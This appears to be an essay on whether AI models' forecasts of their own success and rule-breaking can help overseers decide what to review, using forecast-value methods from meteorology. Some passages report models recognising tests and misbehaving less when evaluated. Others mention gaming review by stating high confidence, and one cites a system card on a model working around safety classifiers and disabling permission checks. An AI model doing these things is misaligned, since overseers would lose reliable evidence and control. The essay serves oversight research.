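The models could see the results of their earlier contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more once it had cut its acceptance rate to about half, although its AUROC did not improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

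A model can raise its profit by accepting fewer contracts. Suppose it is offered 100 contracts, of which it can complete 50, and it earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts all 100, it breaks even. If it accepts only the 50 with the highest forecasts, and can complete 30 of those, it earns $30 and loses $20, for a profit of $0.10 per contract offered. If it declined 50 at random, it would still expect to break even, so the gain comes from information in its forecasts, which it doesn't use when it accepts every contract.

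When the researchers grouped contracts by how much money a model had made so far, a single cut-off in its stated chance of success predicted nearly all of its decisions in each group. But these estimates stayed too high. Even after nine contracts, every model's average forecast was above 50%.

Risk aversion partly made up for this, because the models declined some contracts that were profitable by their own estimates. That caution is a fragile remedy because it might have led them to turn down good contracts if a success had paid $5, and other research has found that models barely adjust to changes in the penalty. The instructions also included advice to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, so an agent without that advice might learn less from experience.

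In a companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) applied a fixed threshold to each model's forecasts to decide which contracts to accept, instead of letting the model decide. When they took the forecasts at face value, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4.1 would have accepted every contract and earned nothing. With the threshold that worked best on the actual results, it would have earned about $0.10 per contract, a relative value of 0.2.

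Even with the best threshold, forecasts helped only when the model could solve a moderate share of the tasks. When it could solve nearly all or nearly none, its forecasts rarely identified the exceptions well enough to change the decision. Self-forecasts are therefore likely to help an overseer most on work where the model's success is uncertain.

### Whether a test record carries over

An overseer who sets a threshold from past results assumes that the relationship between forecasts and outcomes will hold. A correction based on old tasks can be wrong for new ones. Suppose the model in the 100-task example moves to easier work, where its forecasts of 90% and 50% are accurate. The old correction would still lower them to 60% and 20%.

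If each review costs $3, the engineer who uses this correction reviews everything and spends $300. Reviewing nothing would cost $260, because only 26 tasks now fail, and perfect forecasts would cut the cost to $78, so the corrected forecasts have a value of −0.22. If the engineer took the same forecasts at face value, they would review only the 40 doubtful tasks, for a total cost of $180 and a value of +0.44.

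A correction fitted to one version of a model may also fail on the next. More capable Claude models were less overconfident on the Python tasks, so a correction fitted to an older one could make a newer one's forecasts too low. For GPT and Llama models, it would be hard to guess even whether the corrected forecasts would be too high or too low.

Behaviour also changes between model versions, and not all in one direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task, but accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. It also declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. An overseer who had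 measured how well Mythos 5 predicted its own refusals or mistakes would therefore need to repeat the test on Mythos 5.1.

Weather forecasters reassess the value of their forecasts after upgrading a forecasting system. Richardson describes a comparison of an old and a new system on 57 winter cases. The new system was better for every user group shown, with the largest gains for users with low cost-loss ratios. An overseer could likewise give two versions of a model the same tasks and compare the value of their forecasts at the overseer's own cost-loss ratio.

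The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, discusses analysis suggesting that Opus 4.6 can often distinguish tests from real use, even when it doesn't say so. He also writes that the model misbehaves less when it thinks it is being evaluated. *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than recent models did, though results from one testing tool suggested the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's awareness of being tested.

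Suppose a model forecasts that it will break a rule in 2% of cases. It does so in 2% of tests but 6% of real tasks. If a review costs 4% of the loss from a violation, an overseer who relies on the forecast would skip reviews, even though they would be worthwhile in real use. A model that correctly forecast 6% for real use would look too pessimistic in the tests. The forecast question therefore needs to specify the setting, and the outcomes used to check the forecast need to come from that setting.

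If reviewers see only the tasks with low forecasts of success, outcomes from real use are hard to collect, and failures among the other tasks may stay hidden for a long time. A model could also evade review by stating high confidence. Reviewing a random sample of the apparently safe tasks reduces both problems.

These extra reviews need not cost much. With a $6 review and recalibrated forecasts, the engineer in the original example leaves 60 tasks unreviewed. Reviewing six of them at random costs $36 but prevents $24 of losses on average, a net cost of $12, compared with the $80 that the forecasts save. The evidence accumulates slowly, however. Measuring the 40% failure rate among the skipped tasks with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 96 random reviews, and collecting them at this rate would take 1,600 tasks.

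### What one laboratory has published

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists trying "to accurately predict your own behaviors when asked to do so" among the behaviours it calls "broadly safe". Anthropic also wants Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model met both aims, its test record would be a much better guide to real use. However, stating these aims does not show that Claude's forecasts are accurate or that Anthropic uses them to decide what to review.

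The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes ways of assessing conduct, including automated audits, monitoring of use inside the company and analysis of the model's internals. None of its headings names a test that compares the model's forecasts of its own behaviour with what it actually does.

The card does contain other self-reports, from automated interviews about Mythos 5.1's circumstances. The model rated its own sentiment very consistently from one interview to the next, and often noted that it might answer positively only because of its training. These ratings are not a forecast record, because there is no later outcome to compare them with.

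The monitoring results suggest where accurate self-forecasts could be useful. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or launched other agents with permission checks disabled. At a rate of 0.01%, having a person review every completion would be worthwhile only if an incident cost more than 10,000 reviews do.

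Suppose self-forecasts could pick out 1% of completions that contained half of the incidents. That group would have one incident per 200 completions (0.5%), so reviewing it would be worthwhile if catching an incident were worth more than the effort of 200 reviews. Evaluators could use this hypothetical result as a target. The forecasts would also have to find incidents that the existing monitors missed, or find the same incidents with fewer resources.

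### What a usable report should contain

Meteorologists have had to report forecast quality to people with different needs. Thornes and Stephenson (2001), in *How to judge the quality and value of weather forecast products*, propose judging a forecast supplier by measures of both quality and value, including the share of events the forecasts missed, tests of whether the results could be due to chance, and an index that accounts for the user's cost-loss ratio. ECMWF's *Recommendations on the verification of local weather forecasts* gives the European weather centre's member states common guidance for their reports. The guidance is fairly simple so that member states will use it.

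A report on a model's self-forecasts could follow the same approach:

| What to report | Why an overseer needs it |
|---|---|
| The model version, the exact question, the information provided and the time of the forecast | A change to any of these gives a different forecast |
| Whether the acting model saw the forecast | It may have changed its behaviour to match |
| The definition of the outcome and who or what judged it | Partial refusals can change the results, and a judge from the same model family may share the model's blind spots |
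| The number of times the event did and did not occur at each forecast level | The overseer can calculate the value for any costs |
| Results for the base rate, another model's forecasts and the same question about AI agents in general | Asking the model about itself may add nothing |
| Value over a range of cost-loss ratios, at face value and after recalibration on separate tasks | The forecasts may help some users and harm others |
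| The types of task, the dates, and whether the outcomes came from tests or real use | The record may not apply elsewhere |
| Results of random checks on tasks that the forecasts marked as safe | Failures there would otherwise stay hidden |

A report with room for only one of these results should give the counts. When the model forecast a 90% chance of success, it succeeded on 36 tasks and failed on 24. When it forecast 50%, it succeeded on 8 and failed on 32. An engineer can use these counts to work out which tasks to review, whatever a review costs, but can't do so from the Brier score of 0.298 alone.
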